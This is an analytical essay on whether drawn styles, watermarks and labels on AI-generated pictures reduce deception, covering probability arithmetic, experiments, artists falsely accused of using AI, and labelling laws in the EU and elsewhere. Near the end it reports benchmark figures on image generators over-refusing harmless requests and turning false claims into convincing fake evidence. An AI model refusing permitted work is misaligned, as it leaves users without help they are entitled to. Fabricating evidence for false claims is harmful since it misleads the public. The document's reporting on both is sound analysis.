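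The cases described earlier suggest the same thing. According to the director of *Welcome to Chechnya*, viewers felt no less empathy for the film's visibly altered faces than for uncovered ones. Policy messages persuaded Americans about as well when they were labeled as AI-written. Sexual images stamped "FAKE" still harm the women in them.

Some of the AI pictures that have become famous online would fool almost no one about their origin. Russell's article includes one known as "Shrimp Jesus", a haloed, bearded figure with a crustacean's body, floating underwater. The impossible scenes that Peng and colleagues catalogued often put politicians and celebrities in flattering or ridiculous positions. One shows Elon Musk with enormous muscles and a stern face, which the researchers read as a portrait of a strongman. A viewer who knows that Musk doesn't look like that may still absorb the idea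 that he is powerful, much as people do from a campaign poster. Peng and colleagues did not measure how viewers responded, so it remains unclear how much such pictures change opinion.

Farooq and de Vreese (2026), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, note that people who make deceptive AI pictures tend to exploit emotion as well as realism. A drawn style counters the realism, but it does much less to weaken a picture that works by making an idea vivid, frightening or funny. Political cartoonists, for example, have attacked politicians for centuries with drawings that were not meant to look real.

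Suppose a fraudster collects money for a fake charity using a drawing of the flooded hospital, with a frightened child at a window. Donors can see that it is a drawing, and if the style were a recognised machine-made one, they could also see that AI drew it. Neither fact gives them much reason not to donate, because they know from the news that the storm was real, and real charities use illustrations too. The appeal is false about who will receive the money.

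Suppose someone claims that hospital staff abandoned their patients during the storm, and posts a picture of empty corridors and occupied beds. The accusation needs proof, which a photorealistic picture seems to supply. A sceptical reader shown a drawing would still ask how anyone knows. Some readers will believe the accusation anyway because it is shocking or because they already distrust the hospital, and for them the drawing may work almost as well. The three-group experiment would measure how many readers react in each way.

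## What unmarked content gains when other content is marked

Someone who wants people to believe that hospital staff abandoned their patients has no reason to use a generator that draws cartoons or adds a badge. If honest makers use one, implied authenticity could make the unmarked fake look more genuine than it would if nothing were marked. Every voluntary sign has this problem, whether it is a style, a badge or a signed file record.

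### The arithmetic of an unmarked picture

Suppose that 20% of pictures are synthetic and that no human work looks machine-made. Out of 1,000 pictures, 800 are human work and 200 are synthetic. At 50% coverage, 100 of the synthetic pictures carry the sign and the other 100 sit unmarked among the 800. An unmarked picture is therefore synthetic with a probability of 100 in 900, or 11%. In general, if s is the synthetic share and c is the coverage,

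P(synthetic, given unmarked) = s(1 − c) / [s(1 − c) + (1 − s)]

If 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and 90% of those are marked, 20 of the 820 unmarked pictures are AI-generated. That is 2.4%, down from 20% before marking, so viewers who trust unmarked pictures more than they used to are right on average.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 pictures are genuine and 200 are synthetic, and that people believe unmarked pictures at the rate those pictures are genuine and never believe marked ones. With no marks, they believe 80% of all pictures, so they wrongly believe 160 synthetic ones and wrongly doubt 160 genuine ones, a total of 320 mistakes. When 90% of the synthetic pictures are marked, they make about 39 mistakes.

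Suppose that 10 of the 200 synthetic pictures are meant to deceive and that none of their makers marks them. Without marking, viewers believe 8 of the 10. At 90% coverage they believe 9.8, although they make fewer mistakes overall. With these numbers, marking is worthwhile unless believing a deceptive picture does more than about 160 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, such as thinking that a photographer took the picture of the sofa. That much harm is plausible for a fake picture of an atrocity during a riot, but much less so for one of a celebrity's holiday.

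The 2.4% is also an average over all subjects, and deceivers favor some subjects over others. If 100 pictures posted in the hours after a hurricane included 60 real photographs, 10 marked synthetic pictures and 30 unmarked synthetic pictures, then 30 of the 90 unmarked pictures, or one in three, would be synthetic. Someone used to pictures of food and holidays would expect about one in forty.

### When human work looks machine-made

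False alarms are rare for hidden marks. At the 0.1% rate in Google's tests, human work would make up less than 1% of the flagged pictures at 50% coverage. False alarms are a bigger problem when the mark is a visible style. If 5% of the 800 human pictures look machine-made, there would be 40 of them alongside the 100 synthetic pictures in that style. Human work would then make up 29% of the 140 machine-looking pictures.

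| Coverage | Unmarked pictures that are synthetic (no false alarms) | Machine-looking pictures that are human work (5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 67% |
| 50% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 17% |

The risk to illustrators is greatest at the start, when only one or two companies have adopted the style and people still make most of the work that resembles it. The risk never disappears, because those 40 pictures look machine-made no matter how many generators adopt the style.

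A false-positive rate of 5% may be too low. A personal blog post, *AI Didn't Just Generate Images. It Contaminated a Vocabulary*, describes a 2024 University of Chicago study in which expert artists wrongly flagged about 21% of human artworks as AI. With that rate and 50% coverage, 63% of machine-looking pictures would be human work. But the experts were looking for accidental flaws, and a deliberate style that people rarely draw in could bring the rate well below 5%.

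Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, estimated what share of GPT-Image-2 pictures on X carry a detectable mark. Ali collected pictures attributed to the OpenAI model that people had posted in the week after its release in April 2026, and put 200 of them through OpenAI's checker, which found a SynthID watermark in 36. None still had C2PA metadata, which X removes on upload.

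No picture posted before 25 April carried the watermark, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did. Some of the other 19 may have been older pictures that people posted late. OpenAI had apparently just switched the watermark on, almost a month before announcing it. So for a short time, one of the largest companies in the field was producing realistic pictures whose only mark disappeared when people posted them on X.

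### What experiments have found

The most direct test with pictures is *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. In April 2025, 1,354 people in the United States and the EU looked at the same 24 simulated social media posts and said whether they believed each post's claim. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, with six true and six false claims in each half. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. Another group saw faulty labels, which were missing from a third of the AI pictures and wrongly added to a third of the human-made ones.

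The results fit the idea that people used labels as a shortcut, taking a label as a sign that a claim was false and, to some extent, the absence of one as a sign that it was true. The researchers had thought labels might instead make people more careful with every post, or only with the labelled ones. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that didn't. The percentage points are approximate conversions from the odds ratios in the study's statistical model.

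| Post | Correct answers when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI picture | About 3 points more |
| True claim, AI picture | About 5 points fewer |
| False claim, human-made picture | About 3 points fewer |
| True claim, human-made picture | No clear change |

Implied authenticity showed up in the results for false claims with human-made pictures. Labelling only AI-generated content made participants slightly more likely to believe such claims. Many of the old clips that people passed off as Hurricane Melissa were similar, with real footage and a false caption. Participants also became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present, by roughly one percentage point for someone with no leaning towards either answer.

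The evidence is weaker for unlabelled AI pictures, the kind a deceiver would post. People who saw faulty labelling, with a third of the labels missing, were worse at rejecting false claims with AI pictures than people who saw complete labelling. That is to be expected, and it doesn't show that people believed the unlabelled fakes more than they would have in a feed without any labels. Participants also didn't assume that every AI picture was labelled. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without one, although the question was somewhat leading.

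Research on fact-checking found a similar effect some years earlier, in which people find unmarked items more credible when others carry a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A platform therefore can't rely on a help page to teach people that unlabelled content isn't necessarily real.

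However, Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines as AI-generated, and Wu and colleagues cite research in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. Pictures may differ from text. Participants in all of these studies saw the labels only briefly. People who had seen a machine-made style in every app for years might rely on its absence much more, but nobody has tested that.

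### Artists whose work looks wrong

People already accuse human artists of using AI because of their style, even though there is no agreed machine-made style to compare their work with. The blog post on the Chicago study reports that a forum moderator told the artist Ben Moran that even if the painting was genuine, "it's so obviously an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter". It also describes an artist who used broken lines and distorted bodies to depict mental illness, and who moved to more realistic work to escape the accusations. The musician Benn Jordan writes in *Not Everything is AI Art* that every video on his YouTube channel in the past couple of years has drawn comments shaming him for using AI artwork.

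*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites reports that accusations of using AI have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors, as well as newcomers who haven't yet developed a recognisable style. A student can't answer an accusation by pointing to twenty years of similar pictures, as an established illustrator can.

In one Chinese community that buys and sells anime-style drawings, artists accused of using AI can try to clear themselves through a bet called an AI duidu. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part. The accuser and the artist often each deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the price of the artist's work. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, and in several cases the accuser revealed the subject only after the stream had begun. Recognised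 artists and experienced buyers watch and vote on whether the original picture involved AI. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided it had.

Accusers had pointed to details such as extra fingers, merged patches of colour and a braided chain that broke off halfway round a necklace. Participants acknowledged that people sometimes wrongly flag human work because its style resembles AI pictures. An innocent artist who refuses the bet looks guilty, though one accuser conceded that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". Videos that artists posted to prove their innocence sometimes made suspicion worse, because viewers took a missing draft or an unusually tidy sketch as further evidence. One accused artist, an 18-year-old student, reported the online abuse to the police.

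The interviews don't show how often the voters were wrong. Most of the 17 interviewees had been accusers, and only three had been accused. A livestream is good evidence that someone can draw, but it doesn't settle how they made an earlier picture.

A fixed machine-made style could help such artists if most generators adopted it, because implied authenticity also benefits honest people. An illustrator whose work looked nothing like the style would face less suspicion at 90% coverage than today. Artists who happened to draw in a similar style would lose out, and they would have a harder time defending themselves than Moran did, because their work would resemble an official sign of machine origin.

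### Real recordings dismissed as fakes

A politician caught on tape can say that AI made the recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. In 2023, a recording leaked in which the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and others made embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution. Ardol posted a statement saying that opponents had generated it with AI, but *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that investigations found the recording authentic.

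Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement. About 91% expressed distrust of it and 2% accepted it. Many argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, insider jokes and local slang, an argument that would be much weaker now. Others knew Ardol's reputation. In 2024, a British-Israeli presenter shared a recording of Sudan's army chief that really was AI-generated. Of 106 popular replies, 82% expressed distrust of that too, but mostly because of who had posted it. Only about a tenth of the reasons given concerned AI. The most-liked replies on X aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that people on both occasions mainly believed whomever they already trusted.

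A denial can cast doubt on real footage without naming a particular recording. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter citing the news agency AFP, reports that after riots in France in October 2026, President Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest but did not say which images he meant. Some of the images may well have been fake, but people who had filmed real violence couldn't tell whether he meant their footage, and neither could their viewers.

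Signing genuine recordings is the obvious defence, but it has the opposite effect to implied authenticity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a matter of probability. Once most genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one is more likely to be fake. Suppose there are 900 genuine recordings of politicians and 100 fakes. With no signatures, any one of them has a 90% chance of being genuine. If 90% of the genuine ones are signed and none of the fakes are, 90 genuine recordings and 100 fakes remain unsigned, so an unsigned recording has a 47% chance of being genuine.

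If authentic recordings were usually signed, a politician could easily dismiss any unsigned one. The people most likely to hold unsigned recordings include witnesses with old phones and documentary makers like the one in Masnick's example, who might remove the provenance record because it names them. Buchanan's forged Pixel photograph shows that some fakes could also be signed.

### Who is outside each sign

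People who run open-weight models (models with published weights) can avoid every sign, and so can the makers of abusive tools like the ones Ding and Suresh counted. Each sign also has gaps of its own.

| Sign | Who else falls outside it |
|---|---|
| Machine-made style | Companies that prefer to sell realism, and users who restyle a picture in a second tool |
| Visible badge | People who crop it, or who turn it off where the company allows that |
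| Label | Uploaders who don't disclose, on platforms that don't check |
| Invisible watermark | Companies whose marks the common detectors can't read |
| Provenance metadata | Anyone whose file has passed through a platform that removes it |

Gowal and colleagues accept that SynthID won't solve misinformation alone, and that all the major companies would need to adopt it or something similar.

Honest creators may also leave their AI content unlabelled. In the model by Wu and colleagues, viewers value labelled AI content less and detection is unreliable, so some creators do better by hiding their use of AI. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable policy shifts from strict enforcement to partial checks, then to none. If that is right, voluntary labelling could cover less AI content over time, and more harmless AI pictures would go unlabelled alongside the harmful ones.

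Detection software doesn't yet close the gap left by missing labels. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real images, commercial detectors caught 57.6% of the AI-generated misinformation in *SynCred-Bench*, and general-purpose AI models caught 10.5%. Ali got better results by combining five detection methods. Requiring at least two to agree caught 91.5% of the GPT-Image-2 pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of real photographs. However, at least one of the five had evidently learned to recognise that generator, and the pictures were not chosen for being deceptive.

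An estimate of how much deceptive content comes from makers who don't mark their output would be useful, but there are good reasons to distrust one. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, analysed 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026. Content that AI had made or may have made accounted for 24% of everything Full Fact checked, up from 8% a year earlier. Yet Full Fact was unequivocal about AI's role in only 33 of the 112 cases and almost certain in another 13. If fact-checkers often can't be sure that AI was involved, they can hardly identify which tool was used. Any count would also overrepresent mainstream tools, because their watermarks make them easier to identify.

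### Why the common tools still matter

Most of the fakes people encounter are probably made with a few large companies' tools, because someone who wants a quick joke or some attention uses whatever is on their phone. Schneier and Raghavan expect most synthetic speech to come from a few large companies' tools too.

Two fact checks from October 2026 support the same conclusion. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) covers a video that circulated on X as real. OpenAI's checker found a SynthID mark in it from OpenAI's own tools. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (2026), detection software identified a ByteDance video generator as the probable source. Earlier copies of that clip had carried an AI label, which was lost as the clip spread, much as happened with the hospital picture. These two cases are not a representative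 sample, but neither required an unusual tool.

Marking reduces overall belief in deceptive pictures only if enough of them are marked. In the first calculation, viewers believe 80% of pictures when nothing is marked and 97.6% of unmarked pictures when coverage is high. If viewers never believe a marked picture, more than 18 of every 100 deceptive pictures must be marked before people believe fewer of them overall, since 97.6% of the remaining 82 is about 80. If a mark lowers belief by only a tenth, from 80% to 72%, about 69 must be marked.

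Real viewers react less sharply than these imaginary ones. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, labels reduced belief in false claims with AI pictures by about three points and raised belief in false claims with unlabelled human-made pictures by about the same amount. If unlabelled AI fakes got the same boost, roughly half of all deceptive pictures would need a label before labels reduced belief in false claims overall.

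A drawn style can probably withstand more evasion than a label can, because hardly anyone would mistake a drawing for a recording, even if they missed a notice beside it. But a strict style also gives people more reason to switch to tools that don't impose it, and each deceiver who switched would add to the unmarked content.

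## Laws and platform rules that turn on realism

The EU, South Korea, China, India and California now have laws requiring signs of origin on AI-generated content, which can reach companies that would never adopt them voluntarily. None of these laws requires AI pictures to look drawn. But several require less disclosure when a picture is plainly unrealistic, because their main purpose is to stop people mistaking synthetic content for real. A publisher who chooses a cartoon can therefore often skip the visible label that a photorealistic picture would need.

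### Two duties under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers are companies that offer an AI system under their own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. They must put a machine-readable mark in the images, video, audio and text their systems generate, and give people a way to detect it. Deployers are people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency. If they use AI to make a deepfake, they must disclose this in a way people can see or hear.

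A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark to disclose that content is AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) say that people must be able to perceive the disclosure without technical tools. A newspaper in the EU that generates a realistic picture of a flooded hospital therefore has to label it, even if the file carries both a SynthID watermark and a C2PA record. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the best available guide to how regulators will read it.

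Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### What counts as a deepfake

The Commission divides the Act's definition of a deepfake into four criteria, and content has to meet all of them.

1. The content closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
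2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed. An invented but ordinary hospital meets this criterion and a dragon doesn't.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, event or other living thing.
4. The content would falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

Greater photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deepfake, but the Commission adds that "photorealism alone is not determinative". The audience's expectations also matter. Cinema audiences don't expect every background to be real, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors is usually not a deepfake, whereas a fully generated actor probably is. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower isn't a deepfake, however lifelike it looks. Peng and colleagues saw many AI pictures whose absurd subjects disclosed their origin in this way.

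The Commission lists an AI-generated cartoon of an existing image of a historical event as an example of content that is not a deepfake. The drawn style is the only obvious reason, since the event was real and a photorealistic version could easily mislead people.

The example is narrow, though, and two other parts of the guidelines could allow a drawing to count as a deepfake. The Commission takes "truthful" to mean factually correct, whether or not a picture looks like a recording. A drawing of staff walking out on their patients, published as an account of what happened, could therefore appear truthful to readers who know that no camera was there. The Commission also wants deployers to consider children, elderly people and others in the likely audience who are easier to mislead, so a polished computer animation may be riskier than a pencil sketch. Regulators will probably not act against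 most drawings, but they might if a publisher uses one to illustrate a false accusation.

The furniture firm's image of its sofa may well count as a deepfake. The Commission's examples include a generated product image that could mislead buyers, for instance by making the product look better than it is. A photograph of the real sofa placed in a generated living room would usually not count. The test is whether an image would falsely appear authentic, so it probably also covers a fake phone alert, even though that doesn't look like a photograph.

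Realism also matters for chatbots and robots, because providers must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious. The Commission does not consider it obvious with a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal, or with virtual characters that have realistic bodies or human-sounding voices. A plainly mechanical voice might make it obvious, which would give companies a small legal reason to use one.

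### Drawn pictures still need the hidden mark

The provider's duty to mark AI output applies whether or not the output looks realistic. The Commission exempts several kinds of output, including source code, icon-sized graphics, data that only machines read and some internal industrial material, but not cartoons or illustrations. The exemption for standard editing, which covers things like minor colour correction, does not apply when someone uses AI to turn a photograph into a cartoon, because the Commission counts a material change that affects an image's style as more than standard editing.

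Under the Act, a generator that made only drawings would have to mark its output just as a photorealistic one does. Simple drawings are harder to watermark, but the Act requires only what is technically feasible.

The Commission exempts custom synthetic voices that help people with disabilities communicate, provided the voices convey only what the person means to say. A patient who speaks through a clone of their old voice would therefore not need that speech marked as AI-generated.

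### The Code of Practice and its icon

The Commission published a voluntary code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), on 10 June 2026 to help companies show that they comply. It calls for providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in most images, audio and video, because no single technique is good enough yet. The code also requires providers to offer free detection tools.

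Deployers who sign the code must show an icon or label built around the capital letters "AI". The EU offers a free icon in three versions, one with the word "generated", one with "modified" and a plain one that deployers can add information to. In user tests across several member states, the versions with a word were easier to notice and understand. Deployers must put the icon where people will see it without clicking, such as the top right corner, and must repeat it at intervals in videos where possible. The code encourages deployers to work with platforms to keep the icon on the content, but platforms that only host other people's content have no labelling duty under Article 50.

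The Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer still has to disclose the use of AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest disclosing it in a film's credits, an exhibition leaflet or a label just outside the frame. The Commission reads "evidently" strictly. A manipulated photograph that mocks a politician's decisions can qualify, but realistic generated scenes of the Holocaust on social media do not. If a work both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies. Documentaries qualify only in some situations, so the deployer would have to show that a film like *Welcome to Chechnya* does.

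A photorealistic satire therefore needs a discreet label, while a drawn satire of the same scene will usually need none.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems on the market by then had until 2 December to add the hidden mark. Deployers got no extension. Deepfakes made before August need no label, though the Commission encourages people to add one. The rules are too new to judge by their enforcement.

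### Whom the EU rules miss

The duty to visibly disclose deepfakes covers only professional use. In its FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission explains that the Act does not cover someone who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media, unless they regularly earn money from the activity.

Suppose the picture of Black River Hospital had appeared after August 2026, and the Act otherwise applied to everyone involved. The account that described itself as "Real disasters. AI visuals" would have had to label the picture only if the account was a business of some kind. The New Zealand Herald, which ran the picture but didn't generate it, probably wouldn't have had to label it, because the guidelines exclude those who only pass on content that others made with AI. A hobbyist could therefore make a realistic picture and a newspaper could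 publish it without anyone breaking the rule on visible labels. Only the company behind the generator would definitely have had a duty, which was to add a mark that readers couldn't see.

### Rules in other countries

South Korea draws a similar line between realistic and unrealistic output, but makes the AI company responsible for visible labels. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that realistic deepfakes must carry visible labels, while cartoons and stylised art can carry invisible watermarks. Anime News Network notes that allowing invisible watermarks eased worries among makers of webtoons (comics designed for phones) that labels would disrupt reading.

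The official guidance seems a little stricter. According to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*, output that leaves an app needs either a mark that people can perceive or a machine-readable mark together with a notice in text or speech. The accounts are compatible if the app shows the notice when someone downloads a cartoon and the file contains only the machine-readable mark. The guidance always requires realistic deepfakes to carry a label that people can recognise.

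People who merely use AI tools have no duty under the Korean law. The law firm Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives the example of people who put output from OpenAI's Sora in their own content. A hobbyist's realistic video should still have a label, because the generator should already have added one. But users may remove it. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Digital Today that the law gives no basis for punishing ordinary users who do so, and that it doesn't cover platforms such as YouTube. The government has also suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year.

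China's rules go further. Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, describes them as requiring both visible labels and metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video, and Gao and colleagues read them as covering all AI-generated content. On that reading, even a cartoon needs a visible label. But the visible-label requirement builds on a 2022 regulation whose labelling article covers services that might confuse the public, so there is some room to argue that an obvious drawing is exempt.

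In October 2025, India's government proposed that a label cover at least 10% of a picture, about twice the area of the badge that Fu and colleagues tested on a video. The final rules, from February 2026, require a prominent label but set no minimum size. India also makes the label depend on realism, because the rules apply to content that looks real and that people would probably mistake for a real person or event.

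California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, applies regardless of how realistic the content looks. Providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their tools generate, and must also let users add a visible one.

| Place | Realistic AI picture | Plainly drawn AI picture | Who must add the visible sign |
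|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hidden mark, and a visible label if it is a deepfake | Hidden mark, usually no label | The professional who uses the AI |
| South Korea | Visible label | Hidden mark, probably with a notice in the app | The company offering the AI service |
| China | Visible label and metadata | The same, on the broad reading | Mainly the company offering the AI service |
| India | Prominent label | Usually outside the rules | Mainly AI services and platforms |
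| California | Hidden mark, visible one optional | The same | Nobody, unless the user chooses it |

### Platform rules

Platforms' own rules apply to hobbyists as well as businesses. Since May 2026, YouTube has shown its label for photorealistic AI content directly below long videos and on top of short ones (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*). Disclosures for animated or unrealistic content stay in the expanded description, which almost none of Ide and colleagues' participants opened.

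YouTube doesn't require creators to disclose unrealistic content. The exempt examples in its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* include someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world and an AI-generated missile in a fully animated video. Creators do have to disclose realistic scenes of a tornado approaching a real city or hospital workers turning away patients. An animated version of the hospital scene would apparently need no disclosure, even if its maker claimed that the events had happened.

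Of the 40 platforms whose policies Gao and colleagues collected between April and June 2025, 18 had rules or practices for disclosing or labelling AI content, and 14 of those had rules for users. Six of the 14 (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube) required users to disclose AI content that was realistic. OnlyFans and Pixabay required disclosure of all AI content, while Behance and Flickr only recommended it.

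DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv asked for disclosure for a different reason. They wanted to separate machine-made work from human work and protect human creators, so their rules depended on how much of the work AI had done. A drawn style gives no exemption from these rules and, if anything, makes disclosure more important, because AI drawings compete directly with those of the site's illustrators. A drawn style can therefore replace a label meant to keep people from mistaking a picture for a record of an event, but not one meant to protect an illustrator's credit.

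Platforms can also label a drawing as AI-generated when its maker did not have to disclose that. Nine of the platforms in the study said they detect AI content from hidden marks or file records, and 13 added labels automatically in some cases. Since EU law now requires the hidden mark in drawings too, a publisher who chose a cartoon to avoid a label may get one anyway. In the study, only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal a mistaken label, although YouTube now lets creators correct most of them.

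### What the exemption is worth

The exemption gives professional publishers a reason to choose drawings. A publisher that uses a drawing usually avoids the disclosure, the loss of trust it can bring, and the risk of a fine. A news site that needs a picture for an article about flood insurance loses little by using a drawing.

The incentive to use a drawn style is weakest where that style would help most. In the EU, the companies that set generators' default look have no such incentive, because they must add the hidden mark either way. Hobbyists don't have to add a label under the Act, and deceivers will ignore the rule. A publisher who wants realism can add a free icon, which is a much smaller burden than giving up the picture.

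The exemption also means that readers of an unlabelled AI cartoon don't learn that a machine drew it. That is acceptable if the law is only meant to stop people mistaking fakes for recordings. It is harder to reconcile with the Commission's broader aim of helping people distinguish AI content from human work. For drawings, that aim now depends entirely on software.

### Could a law require a style?

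A law that required AI pictures to look drawn would go much further than a labelling law, because it would change the picture rather than add information to it. It would have to define "drawn" precisely enough for companies to know whether a detailed painting or a computer-animated film would pass. It would also ban honest uses, such as the hospital managers' realistic picture for a flood drill.

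In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts are fairly tolerant of disclosure rules in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. A rule requiring a small "AI" icon beside a generated image of a sofa in an advertisement would have a good chance of being upheld under that standard.

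Satire gets more protection. In 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then passed a law against deceptive election content that allowed satire only if it carried a label, in text at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, finding that the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. Mendez objected both to the label's size and to making satirists deliver a message they had not chosen. He at first let the requirement for a spoken notice on audio-only content stand, but ruled in August 2025 that the law violated the First Amendment.

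The ruling was one district court's view of one badly drafted law, and a law requiring a smaller label might survive. But a required style would probably fare worse in court than a label. A parodist can add a notice and keep the parody, but Kohls's joke depended on the voice sounding like Harris, and a rule that made it sound robotic would have ruined it. Courts applying strict scrutiny also ask whether a less restrictive rule would work, and a label is the obvious candidate.

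The government's best reply would be that labels don't work well enough, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments would support this. But it would also need evidence, which nobody has yet produced, that a drawn version of the same scene misleads people less.

European courts weigh a restriction on expression against its purpose, which leaves more room for regulation. But the Commission cites freedom of expression and of the arts as the reason for its lighter rule on satire, and a general ban on realistic AI pictures would be hard to reconcile with that reasoning. A rule that only set the default style would be easier to defend on both continents, because anyone who wanted realism could still ask for it.

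## Turning away from photorealism in sensitive subjects

A general ban on realistic AI pictures would probably fail in court, and Apple dropped its own version within two years. A narrower rule would cover only sensitive subjects, so the furniture firm could still generate a realistic sofa. For sensitive subjects, the generator would use a drawn style unless the user had a purpose that a drawing can't serve and either the consent of the people shown or some similar authority over the scene. The hospital managers planning a flood drill would qualify, because they need to see where the water would reach and the corridor is theirs.

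The main generators' published policies don't make a picture's style depend on its subject, as the proposal would. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* lists photorealism beside charcoal and watercolour as styles a user can ask for, and states that Gemini may remove a picture that seems to break the company's rules. So the subject affects whether the user gets a picture, and the user chooses how it looks.

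### What the generator would have to do

The generator would have to recognise the subject before it made anything, which is easier than working out whether a claim is true. When Ye and colleagues asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified all the false claims in the test as false, though both would still turn many of them into convincing evidence. Grok Imagen 2.0 identified only 58% and Seedream 5.0 Flash 46%, and no model can be sure whether a bridge collapsed ten minutes ago. Under a rule based on subject, the generator would produce a drawing of the collapsed bridge whether or not it had fallen.

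Systems still miss some sensitive subjects and mistake harmless requests for sensitive ones. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, reports that Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests and for 44.0% of those about race. One harmless request that failed on all three attempts described a bartender who had just taken a customer's order. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned nothing for only 0.3% of requests, so this much caution isn't inevitable.

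*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite mistake. It tested 11 generators on 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures, and they refused only 2.45% on average. Five existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful pictures. The paper's own method separately checks whether a picture has relevant content, whether that content is harmful and whether the picture supports the harm. It caught 80.4% or 90.8%, depending on the model that ran it, and wrongly flagged none of 200 harmless pictures. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless pictures would also flag none of 200 about one time in twenty.

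Small error rates matter because most requests are harmless. If 50,000 of a million requests concerned sensitive subjects, and the recogniser caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, it would produce drawings for 45,000 sensitive requests and 19,000 ordinary ones. About three in ten of the drawings would be mistakes. People affected by a mistake would have to ask again if the style were only a default, and wouldn't get the picture they wanted if it were a restriction.

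After recognising the subject, the generator would have to choose a suitable style. A cheerful cartoon of a massacre would be worse than no picture, so the default for grave subjects should probably be something sober, like a plain line drawing or a diagram. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the closest published practice, in which the version that reasons before drawing was trained to turn risky requests into safe ones instead of refusing them. On prompts written to provoke forbidden pictures, 6.7% of that version's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% for the faster version. After filtering, about 99% of outcomes were safe for both.

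How often a safe substitute exists depends on the subject. The table shows results from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* for one version of a newer generator. These prompts were also written to provoke forbidden pictures, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

| Subject of the prompts | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Picture that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
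| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

The system could return an acceptable picture for most political prompts but nearly always had to block sexual ones. OpenAI doesn't explain how the acceptable pictures differed from the ones requested, so the style may not have changed.

The override is the hardest part to design. A deceiver could easily tap a button or lie in a box that asks for a reason. Checking identity documents would stop more people, but it would also shut out students and freelancers, and a dissident might have good reason not to identify themselves. Many professionals also use generators through other software, where nobody is there to tap a button, so the software would have to be able to send the choice as a setting with each request.

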